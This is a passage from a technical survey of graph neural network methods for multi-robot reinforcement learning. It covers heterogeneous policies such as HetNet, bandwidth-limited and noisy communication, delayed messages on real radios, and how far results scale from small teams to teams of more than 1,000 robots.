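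The paper's reported percentage improvements are inconsistent. The abstract gives a range of 5.84% to 707.65%, while the results section gives 5.91% to 1131% for the small setting. The figure 1166.10% is the upper end of three different ranges: over the other methods on larger maps, over MAHAC on small maps, and over MAHAC on medium maps. At least some of these are probably editing errors. The lower ends are all about 6%, which is a safer guide to what HetNet adds on a task that other methods can learn.

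The researchers also reran HetNet with MAHAC using their own public code, but the results did not fully match those they published in 2022. They suspect the difference comes from implementation details or conditions that the earlier paper left out, and they say updates to the test environments don't explain it. PPO still did better than MAHAC in the rerun, but the step counts in the table are less certain than that ranking.

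HetNet has also controlled physical robots, in a single demonstration of a policy trained in simulation. Two sensing robots and one acting robot performed the small FireCommander task on the Robotarium, a remotely operated test site. One sensing robot found a fire, the acting robot went to put out the fire, which it could not sense, and the sensing robots then spread out to look for more.

### When robots of one type need different roles

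Sharing weights within each class keeps every limitation of a fully shared network among robots of the same class. HetNet would treat the two identical robots in Bettini and colleagues' corridor as one class, so they would still have to work out from their readings which should give way.

HetNet has some protection against this. Each robot's input includes its own position, its network has a memory, and it draws its moves at random from the policy's probabilities. Two sensing robots that start in the same cell will soon draw different moves, and from then on their positions and memories differ. This is probably enough to make them spread out in a search task. But it is a form of inferred typing, and Bettini and colleagues' experiments showed that noise can flip roles assigned that way. HetNet's memory might help a robot keep its role, but the HetNet papers do not test this.

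A designer can also define classes by role instead of hardware. Meneghetti and Bianchi give the example of robot football, where identical robots could belong to separate classes for attack, defence and goalkeeping. This works if the designer knows the roles in advance. Splitting the six sensing robots into three scouts and three relays would raise the number of weight sets from two to three and the number of edge types from four to nine, and each group would learn from half as much experience.

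Fixed classes can also separate robots that should behave alike. Meneghetti and Bianchi's padded network trained faster than their separate networks, which suggests that the units had much in common.

In principle, learned groups avoid both mistakes. The method in *Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* regroups agents periodically. It can start with one network shared by all agents or one for each, and nobody has to choose the number of groups. Two sensing robots whose behaviour drifts apart can therefore end up with separate weights, and a sensing robot and an acting robot that turn out to behave alike can share them.

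*Heterogeneous Information-Bottleneck Coordination Graphs for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Duan, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) introduces HIBCG, which learns groups of agents from recent observations and uses them to decide which links to keep. HIBCG penalizes each link by an amount that grows with μ²/(2σ₀²), where μ is the link's strength and σ₀ is a constant that is larger inside a group than between groups. For a link of strength 1, this term is 0.5 inside a group if σ₀ = 1 there, and 2 between groups if σ₀ = 0.5. Links within a group therefore stay dense, while a link between groups survives only if it helps the team enough to outweigh its penalty.

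HIBCG was strongest on StarCraft maps with several unit roles, and removing parts of the method showed that the group-based penalty was the main source of the gain. It added 3.8% to the running time. These results are good evidence that group structure can be learned instead of declared. But HIBCG learns action values, and the whole team shares its message matrices, so the results don't show whether learned groups should also have their own weights under PPO.

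### Mixed teams of 2025 and 2026

Recent systems separate the classes at different points in the network. *Breaking the Pre-Planning Barrier* (2025), for example, only marks the class:

- A label in the input: *Breaking the Pre-Planning Barrier* (2025) plans for drones that collect data and drones that recharge them. One graph covers both, and each node's vector includes its type.
- Separate later layers: *SHRED* (2026) trains simulated vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists with common perception layers, then gives each type its own memory, policy and critic. Each road user pursues its own goal, so this is not a team task. The design avoids a network per agent, which would be costly in traffic scenes with dozens of road users.
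- Separate policies: *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (2025) has teams of drones and observers, whose observations and actions differ. A single shared policy could not fit both, so the researchers' shared baseline has one policy for all drones and one for all observers, with no graph.
- Separate message processing: *Collaborative Planning with Concurrent Synchronization for Operationally Constrained UAV-UGV Teams* (2026) computes attention within the aerial robots and within the ground robots, then between the two. The vectors carry the drones' remaining energy and the terrain that the ground robots can cross.

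*Coordination of Heterogeneous Teams with Uncertain Task Requirements* (2026) extends the use of edge types to a graph that contains tasks as well as robots. The graph has four node types and three edge types, with a separate matrix for each direction of each edge type. Scores for every robot-task pairing determine which robots do which tasks. Impossible pairings, such as sending a robot that is not a scout to observe, have a score of minus infinity and therefore a probability of zero. Meneghetti and Bianchi used the same method to rule out actions that a unit can't take.

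*Heterogeneous Graph Transformers for Simultaneous Mobile Multi-Robot Task Allocation and Scheduling* (Altundas, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar graph network to scheduling and trains it by reinforcement learning. The network assigned 164% more feasible tasks than classical heuristics in under 4% of their running time, and 232% more than an exact solver in 0.03% of its time. The exact solver had presumably hit a time limit, since it would normally do at least as well if it ran to the end. The network plans for the whole team at once, so these results show the value of a typed graph for central planning, not for robots that decide separately from their neighbours' messages.

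*Safe Heterogeneous Multi-Agent RL with Communication Regularization for Coordinated Target Acquisition* (Calzolari, Sumathy and colleagues, 2026) describes the system closest to HetNet. Two aerial robots, which can move in any direction, and one ground robot, which has to turn to change course, search a simulated 10-metre square for three targets. The aerial robots sense up to 3 metres and the ground robot up to 1.5. Robots within 4.5 metres of each other exchange messages through a graph attention layer, and each then uses an output network suited to its way of moving. A safety filter checks each robot's proposed move against the places its neighbours could reach, and scales the move down if a collision is possible. Training uses multi-agent PPO with a critic that averages over the team.

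Calzolari and colleagues tested four reward schemes in 200 simulated searches of 100 steps each. Rewarding only progress towards the nearest target produced almost no useful behaviour. With a bonus for reaching a target, the team usually reached one or two of the three. Adding a collision penalty made little difference.

The last scheme also rewarded robots for sending messages unlike their teammates'. Policies trained this way were more consistent and divided the work more evenly between aerial and ground robots. They also earned the highest reward in training, but part of that came from the message reward itself. With two teammates, it can add 0.2 per step, or 20 points over 100 steps, the same as two bonuses for reaching a target.

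The experiments compare only rewards, with no rival method and no version in which the robots share one output network. Because there is only one ground robot, sharing by class is the same as giving that robot its own network. The study shows that a graph policy trained with PPO can control robots that move in different ways, but not how much the class-specific part contributes.

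## What happens when messages are short, noisy or lost?

A robot's radio can send only a limited number of bits per second, and some of them arrive wrong, late or not at all. Most of the training described so far ignores this. Cuzin-Rambaud and colleagues list which communication constraints researchers have tested on eleven graph methods that exchange messages during execution:

| Constraint | Methods tested under it |
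|---|---|
| Limited range | DGN, LSC, MAGE-X, MAGEC, GPPO, HetGPPO, HetNet |
| Limited bandwidth | HetNet |
| Noisy messages | MAGEC, HetGPPO |
| Lost messages | MAGEC |

The other four methods, which include GA-Comm and MAGIC, appear under no constraint at all.

The list covers noise even less than the table suggests. Bettini and colleagues added noise to the readings of HetGPPO's robots, and MAGEC's simulator did the same. Noisy readings reach teammates through messages, but neither test corrupted the messages in transit. The HetNet entry relies on the 2022 paper and omits later experiments with noisy channels. The list has no entry for delay.

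### Turning a vector into bits

In HetNet, robots send messages as strings of 0s and 1s. HetNet trains these messages with the same Gumbel-softmax trick that GA-Comm uses to cut links. In its usual form, the trick produces one bit as follows.

1. The encoder gives one score to the value 1 and another to the value 0, for example 1.0 and 0.
2. The sender adds a random number to each score. If the random numbers are 0.2 and 0.5, the totals are 1.2 and 0.5.
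3. The higher total wins, so the bit is 1. With these scores, 1 wins in 73% of draws, which is the probability a softmax would give it.
4. For the backward step, a smooth function replaces the choice. It divides both totals by a constant τ, called the temperature, and applies a softmax.

With τ = 1, the smooth value is 0.67 and its slope with respect to the first score is 0.22, so the encoder receives a usable gradient. With τ = 0.1, the value is 0.999, almost a true bit, but the slope is only 0.009. A low temperature makes the approximation more accurate but usually gives the encoder only a small gradient to learn from.

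The abstract of *Heterogeneous Policy Networks for Composite Robot Team Communication and Coordination* claims a 200-fold reduction in bandwidth. The figure comes from the 2022 experiments on Predator-Capture-Prey, where HetNet with 32-bit messages used less than one 200th of the bits that the other methods needed for their real-valued messages and finished in fewer steps. With 64-bit messages it needed 9.90 steps on average, against 9.98 in the main comparison, so converting messages to bits did not measurably slow the team. The team slowed gradually as messages got shorter.

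The 2022 paper counts 64 bits for each single-precision number, but single precision takes 32. Correcting this halves the reported saving to about 100-fold. Packet headers reduce it further. A message of 128 single-precision numbers takes 512 bytes and a 32-bit message takes 4, a ratio of 128. With the minimum 28 bytes of standard internet headers added to each, the sizes become 540 and 32 bytes, a ratio of about 17. The count also assumes that the receiver needs only the transmitted bits, although HetNet's published attention formula uses the sender's full vector.

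The extended paper repeated the bandwidth test on FireCommander, and HetNet beat the other methods at every message length. But none of the other methods learned the task, so this comparison provides little evidence about compression.

### Sending fewer numbers

Another way to save bandwidth is to keep real-valued messages but make them shorter. In *Bandwidth-constrained Variational Message Encoding for Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Duan, Lu and colleagues (2025) first tested how this affects win rates in StarCraft battles by cutting message length from 30% of the observation's length to 5%. They used DICG, which links all agents, and GACG, which learns a sparse set of links. Win rates fell for both, but fell further for GACG because each message matters more when there are fewer links.

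Their method, BVME, adds a penalty that makes the network choose what to keep. Two small layers turn each number in the message into a mean μ and a spread σ. During training, the message is a random draw from that bell curve, and each number adds this penalty to the training error:

½ ( (σ² + μ²) / σ₀² − 1 + log(σ₀² / σ²) )

The constant σ₀ is the spread of a reference message that carries no information. With σ₀ = 0.1, a number with mean 5 and spread 1 receives a penalty of about 1,297, while one with mean 0.1 and spread 0.1 receives 0.5. The network therefore learns to send a strong, distinctive signal only where it improves the team's results enough to outweigh the penalty. Another constant scales the penalty.

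The network that chooses actions has to receive the random draw. When it received only the mean, with the penalty unchanged, the win rate fell from 88% to 82% on one map and from 80% to 72% on another. Duan and colleagues explain that the model can then pack detail into the mean, so the penalty no longer limits what the agents use.

They also compared BVME with GACG, giving GACG much longer messages. The win rates are averages over five training runs:

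| Method and message length | Eight units of two types | Eight marines against nine |
|---|---|---|
| GACG, 30% of observation | 86.8% | 78.8% |
| BVME, 10% | 86.8% | 78.3% |
| BVME, 7.5% | 87.3% | 80.2% |
| BVME, 5% | 91.6% | 84.1% |

BVME did about as well or better using messages with a third to a sixth as many numbers. Its gain of about five points at the shortest message length is less certain. Changing σ₀ and the weight of the penalty moved BVME's win rate by six to ten points, so tuning matters as much as the difference between the methods. When Duan and colleagues added BVME to DICG, the win rate stayed at 86% on the first map and rose from 80% to 82% on the second. This fits their view that careful encoding matters most when agents have few links.

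BVME limits how many numbers a message contains, but not how many bits each number takes. During execution, agents use the means, which are real numbers. If an observation has 100 numbers, a 5% message has five, which take 160 bits in single precision, compared with 64 bits for a HetNet message. BVME compresses the output of the last graph layer. GACG computes its graph layers at a proxy, so the reported saving covers what each agent receives from the proxy, not what it sends there. Like GACG, BVME learns action values, so its results may not hold for policy gradients.

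### When bits flip

The HetNet researchers tested noise by flipping bits at random between the sender's encoder and the receiver's decoder. Their basic model is a standard one for radio, in which constant background noise of random strength is added to the signal. The chance that any one bit flips is

p = Q( √(2E/N) )

where E/N is the signal-to-noise ratio per bit, and Q(x) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value above x.

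Engineers quote the ratio in decibels (dB), which are ten times its base-10 logarithm. At 3.24 dB the ratio is 10^0.324, about 2.11. The square root of twice that is 2.05, and Q(2.05) is about 0.02, so 2% of bits flip. A 16-bit message arrives intact with probability 0.98¹⁶, about 72%. Another 24% of messages have exactly one wrong bit. The same calculation for other levels gives:

| Signal-to-noise ratio per bit | Bits flipped | 16-bit messages intact |
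|---|---|---|
| 6 dB | 0.2% | 96% |
| 3.24 dB | 2.0% | 72% |
| 0 dB | 7.9% | 27% |
| −3 dB | 15.8% | 6% |

Two further models make the noise depend on who is talking to whom:

- Range-based noise divides E/N by the distance between the two robots. At 3.24 dB, robots four cells apart would have 15% of their bits flipped. The paper justifies this model by the inverse square law, but its formula divides by the distance and not by its square, which would give 30%. Real signals would therefore fade faster than these do.
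- Type-based noise multiplies E/N by a constant for each edge type, to represent mismatched radios. The researchers used 0.8 for links between sensing and acting robots, which raises the error rate at 3.24 dB from 2.0% to 3.3%.

HetNet was trained with 16-bit messages under each noise model on the smallest version of Predator-Capture-Prey, and the results were averaged over three runs. With constant noise at 3.24 dB, the team took 4.57% more steps than with a perfect channel. At negative dB values, it took close to 20 steps, about as many as a HetNet team that exchanges no messages. Results with type-based noise were only slightly worse than with constant noise.

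Range-based noise clearly slowed the team even when the signal was strong, although messages still helped as long as the signal-to-noise ratio was positive. The researchers conclude that HetNet handles noise poorly when it keeps changing during learning. The slowdown may also be partly because dividing by distance weakens every link longer than one cell, so the robots face more errors on average at the same nominal level.

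The 4.57% figure is a good sign but weak evidence of robustness. If the team needs about ten steps, as it did in 2022, the loss is about half a step. The network also trained with the noise throughout, so it could adapt to it. A policy trained on a clean channel might do much worse under the same noise. The task is also forgiving, because the prey stands still and a sensing robot can report it again at the next step.

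The receiver's gradient could reach the sender through the bit flips, although the paper describes the flips as impossible to differentiate. For a given set of flips, each bit b arrives as either b or 1 − b, so the derivative is 1 or −1. The sender would then get a gradient with the wrong sign for 2% of its bits at 3.24 dB, and for nearly half of them in very heavy noise.

Ordinary Wi-Fi behaves differently from all three models. Each packet carries a checksum, and the receiver discards any packet that fails the check, so noise on the link mostly shows up as missing messages for the robots.

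### When messages or robots disappear

*Graph Neural Network-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Resilient Distributed Coordination* (Goeckner, Sui and colleagues, 2024) is the main test of missing messages. It introduces MAGEC, in which robots patrol a set of points joined by paths. They aim to keep average idleness low, which is the average time since a robot last visited each point. Each robot builds a graph of the points and the teammates it knows about, then uses a graph network to choose its next path. The robots share one policy, trained with multi-agent PPO.

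Goeckner and colleagues trained a team of four robots without failures, then tested a team of six on a different map, in a simulator with walls and sensor noise. They averaged three 30-minute runs per setting. Robots sent their positions at most once per second, along with notices when they reached a goal or a teammate failed. Every message had the same fixed chance of arriving. In half the tests, the researchers also removed two robots, one at a time, at set moments.

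MAGEC kept idleness far lower than three patrolling methods that use no graph network (AHPA, SEBS and CBLS) when sensing range was unlimited and every message arrived. But much of the gap may exist because MAGEC's robots can sense how long ago a point within range was last visited, and the other methods do not use such observations.

The harder setting limited sensing to 40 metres and delivered only 10% of messages. MAGEC did best when robots failed, with SEBS close behind in some tests. AHPA sometimes beat MAGEC when no robots failed, because its robots can follow a fixed patrol order without messages. But they must be notified when a teammate drops out, and idleness became extremely high when that notice was lost. MAGEC does not depend on any single message. Its robots coped with failures even though training had included none, probably because the policy responds only to the current graph,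 which no longer includes a missing robot.

MAGEC performed nearly as well with 10% of messages as with all of them, but much worse with none. This is plausible for patrolling, because a robot can still use a teammate's position to choose its next path when that position is several seconds old. If a robot reports its position once per second and each report has a 10% chance of arriving, a teammate receives at least one report within 30 seconds with probability 1 − 0.9³⁰, about 96%.

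These results do not show that learned messages work equally well when some are lost. MAGEC's robots send plain facts, such as positions, and do all the message passing on their own computers. A robot that misses an update can keep using the old position, whereas a method that exchanges hidden vectors several times per step has to wait or continue without them. The simulated losses were also independent of one another and of distance, but real radios tend to lose many messages in a row when a robot moves behind a wall.

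### Late messages on real radios

Blumenkamp and colleagues ran narrow-passage experiments with five wheeled robots, in which a message even a fraction of a second old could cause a collision. The robots moved at up to 1.5 metres per second, so two driving towards each other could get 15 centimetres closer in 50 milliseconds. The researchers counted a collision when two robots came within 32 centimetres of each other. They treated 50 milliseconds as roughly the longest acceptable delay, beyond which a message might miss the step it was meant for.

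By default, the software sends a separate copy of each message to every recipient, and the radio retries up to seven times if it receives no confirmation. Five robots that all talk to one another then need 20 transmissions per exchange, plus repeats, and these compete for the same channel. Even at 20 messages per second, some delays exceeded the time between decisions. Broadcasting each message once gave better results and took only five transmissions per exchange, although some messages were lost.

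They then separated the effects of the robots' hardware, their timing and the radio by running the same policy in five ways, with 192 runs each:

| Where the policy ran | Success rate | Median time to finish |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 95.8% | 6.3 s |
| One computer, all robots in step | 90.1% | 9.1 s |
| One computer, robots out of step | 85.9% | 9.1 s |
| On the robots, through a Wi-Fi router | 59.4% | 9.8 s |
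| On the robots, direct radio | 70.3% | 9.9 s |

Robots are out of step when each runs its network on its own clock and uses the last messages it received. This alone lowered the success rate by about four points, which could be chance with this number of runs. Moving the policy onto the robots and sending messages through a router lowered it by another 26.5 points. Sending messages by direct radio instead recovered about 11 of those points, which the researchers attribute to less competition for the channel.

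By contrast, most of the increase in median time appeared as soon as real robots replaced simulated ones, before they sent each other any messages by radio, so it comes mainly from how the robots move. When Blumenkamp and colleagues added message delay to the simulation, success rates dropped sharply as the delay grew, while the time to finish changed much less. Late messages therefore mostly cause crashes and do little to slow the robots that get through.

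The policy was trained on messages that arrived instantly, and delays were added only in testing. HetNet was trained with bit flips and coped with moderate noise, so training with realistic delays is an obvious remedy to try. *A Scalable Multi-Robot Framework for Decentralized and Asynchronous Perception-Action-Communication Loops* (2023) addresses the timing problem through system design, letting robots sense, act and communicate without waiting for one another. Its graph networks learn by imitating a central controller, so the paper does not show whether policies trained with policy gradients can cope with late messages.

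## How many agents have these methods been shown to handle?

Blumenkamp and colleagues' narrow-passage tests used five real robots. Simulated teams range from the two robots in HetGPPO's experiments to the 1,024 on which Zhang, So and colleagues (2024), in *GCBF+*, ran a collision-avoidance network. These numbers do not rank the methods, because the experiments behind them support three different claims:

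- Direct training: the whole team learns together at its full size.
- Zero-shot transfer: a small team learns, and a larger team runs the same weights unchanged.
- Continued training: a larger team starts from the small team's weights and keeps learning.

Suppose three robots learn the warehouse search, and ten robots then start with the weights they learned. If the ten search badly at first but do well after another million training steps, the experiment is evidence that continued training works and that zero-shot transfer does not.

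The table sorts the main experiments by claim. They include work from a sequel to the first GPG paper. In this sequel, *Graph Policy Gradients for Large Scale Unlabeled Motion Planning with Constraints* (Khan, Kumar and Ribeiro, 2019), the robots work out among themselves which one goes to which goal.

| Method | Training team | Test team | Claim | Space | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPG, assigned goals | 3, 5, 10 | Same | Direct training | Open plane | Reward converged at every size |
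| GPG, assigned goals | 3 or 5 | 51, 101 | Zero-shot | Goals up to 100 units away | Snapshots of formations |
| GPG, free choice of goals | 3, 5, 10 | Same | Direct training | Plane, with and without obstacles | Reward near its maximum |
| GPG, free choice of goals | Small team | Larger teams | Zero-shot | Goals further away than in training | 12 to 15 seconds slower than a central planner |
| GPG, rerun by Nayak and colleagues | 3, 7, 10 | Same | Direct training | Arena with obstacles | 8%, 3% and 0% of episodes completed |
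| InforMARL | 3, 7, 10 | Same | Direct training | Arena with obstacles | 100% completed at every size |
| InforMARL | 3 | 15 | Zero-shot | Arena with up to 10 obstacles, more crowded than in training | 100% completed, 1.28 collisions per agent |
| ExpoComm | 20 to 100 | Same | Direct training | Grid worlds, upkeep planning | Best method in most scenarios |
| SCoUT | Hundreds | Same | Direct training | Grid worlds | Stayed effective as teams grew |
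| BayesG | 167 junctions | Same | Direct training | Road network like Manhattan's | Beat the methods compared |
| Bousias and colleagues' drones | 8 | 512 | Zero-shot | Simulated airspace | 0.5 collisions per drone |
| GCBF+, crowded | 8 | 1,024 | Zero-shot | Squares 8 or 16 wide, cube 4 wide | Over 80% of robots never collided |
| GCBF+, with obstacles | 8 | 1,024 | Zero-shot | Square 32 wide, cube 12 wide | Over 98% reached their goals safely |
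| HetGPPO | 2 | 2 | Direct training | Corridor and wall passages | Solved tasks that defeated a shared network |
| HetNet | 3, then 5 | 5 | Continued training | 5 × 5 grid, then 10 × 10 | 3 million samples instead of 15 million |
| HetNet | 5, then 10 | 10 | Probably continued training | 10 × 10 grid, then 20 × 20 | Beat other methods trained from scratch |
| Howell and colleagues' transport robots | 4 | 8, 10, 15 | Zero-shot | Simulated building site | Capabilities beat an index |
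| Kim and colleagues' mixed robots | 8 | 128 | Zero-shot | Simulated navigation | 95.2% reached their goals without a collision |

The three zero-shot tests that measured a success or collision rate with more than 100 robots are those of Bousias and colleagues' drones, GCBF+, and Kim and colleagues' mixed robots. None of these methods learned by policy gradient. Among the policy-gradient methods in the table, the largest team with measured zero-shot results has 15 agents.

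### Training the whole team at once

Khan and colleagues trained ten robots for formation flying in about nine hours. In their follow-up paper, N robots had to cover N goals, and any robot could take any goal. Training ten robots took seven to eight hours, and training time grew exponentially with team size. The main part of the reward was a penalty equal to the distance from the worst-covered goal to its nearest robot. Each robot sensed its two nearest goals and its one or two nearest teammates.

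Khan and colleagues found that two graph layers were enough for three or five robots, while four layers worked best for ten. GPG came close to the maximum reward for all three team sizes, but a policy gradient with a fully connected network failed even with three robots.

Nayak and colleagues got a very different result from GPG. They used its published code and settings, and their search for better settings found none. In their navigation task, all the robots reached their goals in 8% of episodes with three robots, 3% with seven and none with ten. (These figures are for links that changed as the robots moved. Fixed links gave 7%, 1% and 0%.)

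The sequel helps explain the gap. In one version of its task, GPG still learned with disc-shaped obstacles present when each robot sensed the positions of those nearest to it. This supports Nayak and colleagues' explanation that GPG failed because it lacked information about obstacles. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the tasks and rewards differ, and the sequel reports reward curves instead of the share of episodes completed.

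The share of episodes in which every agent reaches its goal can fall as teams grow even if no individual agent gets worse. Recurrent multi-agent PPO, which was given the positions of all objects, completed 96% of episodes with three agents, 88% with seven and 79% with ten. If agents succeeded or failed independently, these figures would mean that about 98.6%, 98.2% and 97.7% of individual agents reached their goals, and most of the decline would come from requiring all of them to succeed. InforMARL completed 100% of episodes at all three sizes.

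For larger teams, the evidence for direct training comes mostly from methods that limit who talks to whom, such as ExpoComm and SCoUT. Cuzin-Rambaud and colleagues list the largest team in the tests of eleven methods:

- 60 for DGN and LSC, and 50 for MAGE-X
- 27 for LTS-CG, which learns its graph from the agents' recent history
- 20 for GA-Comm and MAGIC
- 10 for GACG and HetNet
- 6 for MAGEC
- 2 for GPPO and HetGPPO

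The list is only a rough guide. LSC controlled 64 agents in its main battle, and MAGEC's entry is a zero-shot result because its six robots ran a policy trained with four.

### Giving each agent its own share of the credit

Large teams are hard to train partly because it is hard to tell from a shared reward how much any one agent contributed. Suppose the team's reward is the average of its members' rewards, a good move raises one agent's own reward by 1, and the other agents' rewards vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. In a team of ten, the move raises the average by 0.1, about a third of the random variation of 0.3. In a team of a thousand, it raises the average by 0.001, about a thirtieth of the random variation of 0.03.

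In *Factored Value Functions for Graph-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Rashwan, Briggs and colleagues (2026) use a critic that predicts a separate value for each agent. They assume an influence graph, in which an edge from i to j means that agent i's state and action can affect agent j's next state and reward. Every agent also has an edge to itself.

Crediting agent i with every reward it could have influenced can make the estimates noisy, and on large graphs they may diverge. A reward t steps in the future counts if it belongs to an agent within t + 1 edges of i, and the number of such agents can grow exponentially with t, faster than the discount factor shrinks their rewards.

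The diffusion value function instead divides each reward among the agents that can influence it:

V_D(s) = E[ Σₜ Γᵗ⁺¹ Rₜ ], starting from state s, with Γ = γ A D⁻¹

- Rₜ is the list of all agents' rewards at step t.
- A has a 1 in row i and column j if agent i influences agent j, and 0 otherwise.
- D is a diagonal matrix that holds the number of agents influencing each agent.
- γ is the discount factor.

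Multiplying by Γ splits each agent's reward equally among the agents that influence it and discounts the shares by γ. A reward that arrives later is split more times, so its credit spreads further.

For example, three robots stand in a line, with robot 2 linked to both others, and γ is 0.9. If robot 3 earns 1 point at once, robots 2 and 3 each get 0.45 and robot 1 gets nothing. If robot 3 earns the point one step later, the shares are discounted and split again. Robot 2's half is split equally among all three robots, and robot 3's half is split equally between robots 2 and 3. Robot 1 ends up with 0.135 and the others with about 0.34 each. The total is 0.81, or 0.9², the same as with discounting alone.

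Splitting credit among the agents leaves the total unchanged, so the average of the agents' values always equals the team's ordinary value. A policy that raises at least one agent's value and lowers none is therefore better for the team. Training is still not guaranteed to find the best policy.

Rashwan and colleagues put this critic into advantage actor–critic, a policy-gradient method without PPO's clipping. They tested it on a firefighting task, a graph-colouring problem and two radio power-control problems. It beat both a team-wide critic and the simpler local one, by up to 11% in average reward. The agents share their policy and critic weights, so the networks can also be applied to graphs of other sizes.

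The method needs a known, fixed influence graph, so it suits traffic lights or radio masts better than moving robots. It also discounts rewards by distance, which could hurt performance in tasks where far-apart agents have to coordinate. Training in these tests was still centralised.

### Running a small team's weights on a larger one

Khan and colleagues proposed zero-shot transfer to avoid GPG's long training times. They trained three or five robots on nearby goals, which robots find by chance sooner than distant ones. They then used the same weights for teams of 51 and 101, with goals up to 100 units away.

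Khan and colleagues found that training three robots with information from their direct neighbours was enough for them to learn the arrowhead formation. A figure of eight needed more communication because the robots' paths cross, so the researchers trained five robots with information from up to three edges away. In AirSim, a drone simulator, 11 drones also formed an arrowhead, though they tended to oscillate around their goals instead of hovering.

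The evidence for these larger teams consists of snapshots of completed formations. Khan and colleagues call 51 and 101 arbitrary choices, not limits, but they give no success or collision rates for either size. The snapshots show that the transfer can work, but not how often it fails or whether a team of 101 does worse than a team of 11.

In the follow-up paper, Khan, Kumar and Ribeiro compared GPG with CAPT, a central planner that knows where every robot and goal is and guarantees collision-free paths when there are no obstacles. GPG's robots took about 12 to 15 seconds longer to cover the goals. That gap stayed roughly the same as the team grew and the goals moved further away, so it is proportionally smaller on longer journeys. Time to goal does not measure collisions, however, and they leave guaranteed collision avoidance for future work.

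InforMARL's transfer test is smaller but much better measured. Nayak and colleagues trained separate policies with 3, 7 and 10 agents and ran each on teams of 3, 7, 10 and 15, for 100 episodes per combination. Each episode had a random number of obstacles, up to ten. The results for the smallest and largest training teams were:

| Test team | Trained with 3: episodes completed | Trained with 3: collisions per agent | Trained with 10: episodes completed | Trained with 10: collisions per agent |
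|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 0.40 | 99% | 0.49 |
| 7 | 100% | 0.74 | 100% | 0.70 |
| 10 | 100% | 0.95 | 100% | 0.87 |
| 15 | 100% | 1.28 | 99% | 1.20 |

An episode counts as completed if every agent reaches its goal, even if agents collide along the way. With 15 agents and 1.28 collisions each, a completed episode contains about 19 collisions, which would be a failure for physical robots.

Transferring the weights to a larger team caused very little of the increase in collisions. Ten agents running weights learned by three had 0.95 collisions each, compared with 0.87 for ten agents running weights learned by ten. Nayak and colleagues attribute the increase to the environment getting denser as agents are added. Their table is consistent with this, since collisions rise with team size by nearly the same amount under both policies. They suggest reducing collisions with a stricter penalty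 or a safety layer.

Agents also had to agree on their goals in three other tasks: covering a set of goals, forming a regular polygon around a landmark, and spacing themselves along a line. When seven agents used weights trained with three, they succeeded in 99% to 100% of episodes. They finished about as fast as seven agents trained together with recurrent multi-agent PPO and given global information. In the polygon task, agents trained to form a triangle formed a seven-sided figure without further training.

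### From eight robots to 1,024

GCBF+ doesn't learn from rewards. It learns a control barrier function, which gives each robot a number h calculated from its own state and what it senses nearby. The number should be zero or more as long as the robot can still avoid a collision. The policy must then satisfy

dh/dt + αh ≥ 0

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant. With α = 1 and h = 0.5, h may fall by at most 0.5 per second. The permitted rate shrinks as h does, so h never drops below zero.

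Zhang and colleagues prove that one function of this kind keeps a team of any size safe if every robot obeys the condition. The trained network only approximates such a function, and they consider verifying that it always keeps the robots safe difficult, if not impossible.

Training works roughly as follows.

1. Eight simulated robots run the current policy among eight obstacles.
2. In most of the tests, a situation counts as safe if the robot avoids collisions for the next 32 steps, and as unsafe if it is already in a collision.
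3. The network adjusts h to agree with these labels and adjusts the policy to satisfy the condition on h.
4. Among the actions that satisfy the condition, training favours the one closest to what a simple goal-seeking controller would do.

The whole process takes about three hours on one graphics card. Training uses the actions of neighbouring robots, but a deployed robot doesn't need them because its neighbours follow the same policy.

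The first set of tests had no obstacles. Zhang and colleagues raised the number of robots from 8 to 1,024 without enlarging the space. They simulated five kinds of robot, three that moved in two dimensions and two drones, and averaged the results of 96 runs for each setting. A robot counted as safe if it never collided, and as successful if it was also at its goal by the end.

More than 80% of the robots stayed safe in teams of over 1,000. The remaining share could still mean up to about 200 robots in a collision. GCBF+ had its clearest lead on the robots that are hardest to control. Its success rate was 44 points higher than InforMARL's for car-like robots and 45 points higher for a realistic model of a small drone. (Zhang and colleagues write "44% higher", but their other figures only fit if these are percentage points.)

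InforMARL's robots reached their goals nearly 100% of the time at every size, but collided more often as the space filled up. InforMARL had behaved the same way in Nayak and colleagues' tests, although Zhang and colleagues trained it with a different reward. The simulation also favours InforMARL, since robots keep moving after a crash and can still reach their goals. GCBF+'s robots were safer, but fewer of them arrived, probably because they blocked one another and the goal-seeking controller could not resolve the deadlock.

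The comparison depends to some extent on tuning. InforMARL did well with a collision weight between 1 and 10 in its reward. With smaller weights its policies were less safe, and with larger ones too few robots reached their goals. GCBF+ was less sensitive to its own settings.

The second set of tests added up to 128 obstacles, and here more than 98% of GCBF+'s robots succeeded, even in teams of 1,024. That looks inconsistent with the weaker results in an empty space until one works out how crowded each test was. On the plane, every robot has a radius of 0.05 and senses objects up to 0.5 away. Ignoring the edges of the square, robots placed at random have this many others within range at the start:

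| Test on the plane | Robots | Width of square | Other robots within sensing range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 8 | 4 | 0.3 |
| With obstacles | 1,024 | 32 | 0.8 |
| No obstacles, car-like robots | 1,024 | 16 | 3.1 |
| No obstacles, simpler robots | 1,024 | 8 | 12.6 |

In the test with obstacles, the team was 128 times larger than in training, but each robot had on average fewer than one other robot in range, and the obstacles were no denser than in training. In the cube, the 1,024 drones had more room each than the eight drones used in training. The 98% result is good evidence that adding robots in proportion to the space does little harm. It is much weaker evidence about crowded conditions, for which the tests without obstacles are more informative.

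Zhang and colleagues also flew real drones. Six small quadcopters swapped places across a circle in 32 trials without a collision, and in eight more trials they did the same around large static obstacles. The largest group had eight drones, as in training. A laptop ran the controller for all of them and simulated their obstacle sensors from their known positions, so the flights did not test onboard computing or real sensing.

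### Teams whose members differ

HetGPPO's experiments used two robots, and its design allows only one of the three claims. Each robot has its own network, so a team of ten requires training all ten. Robots with separate networks learned in teams of eight in the *System Neural Diversity* experiments, but those tests were mainly meant to check a measure of diversity.

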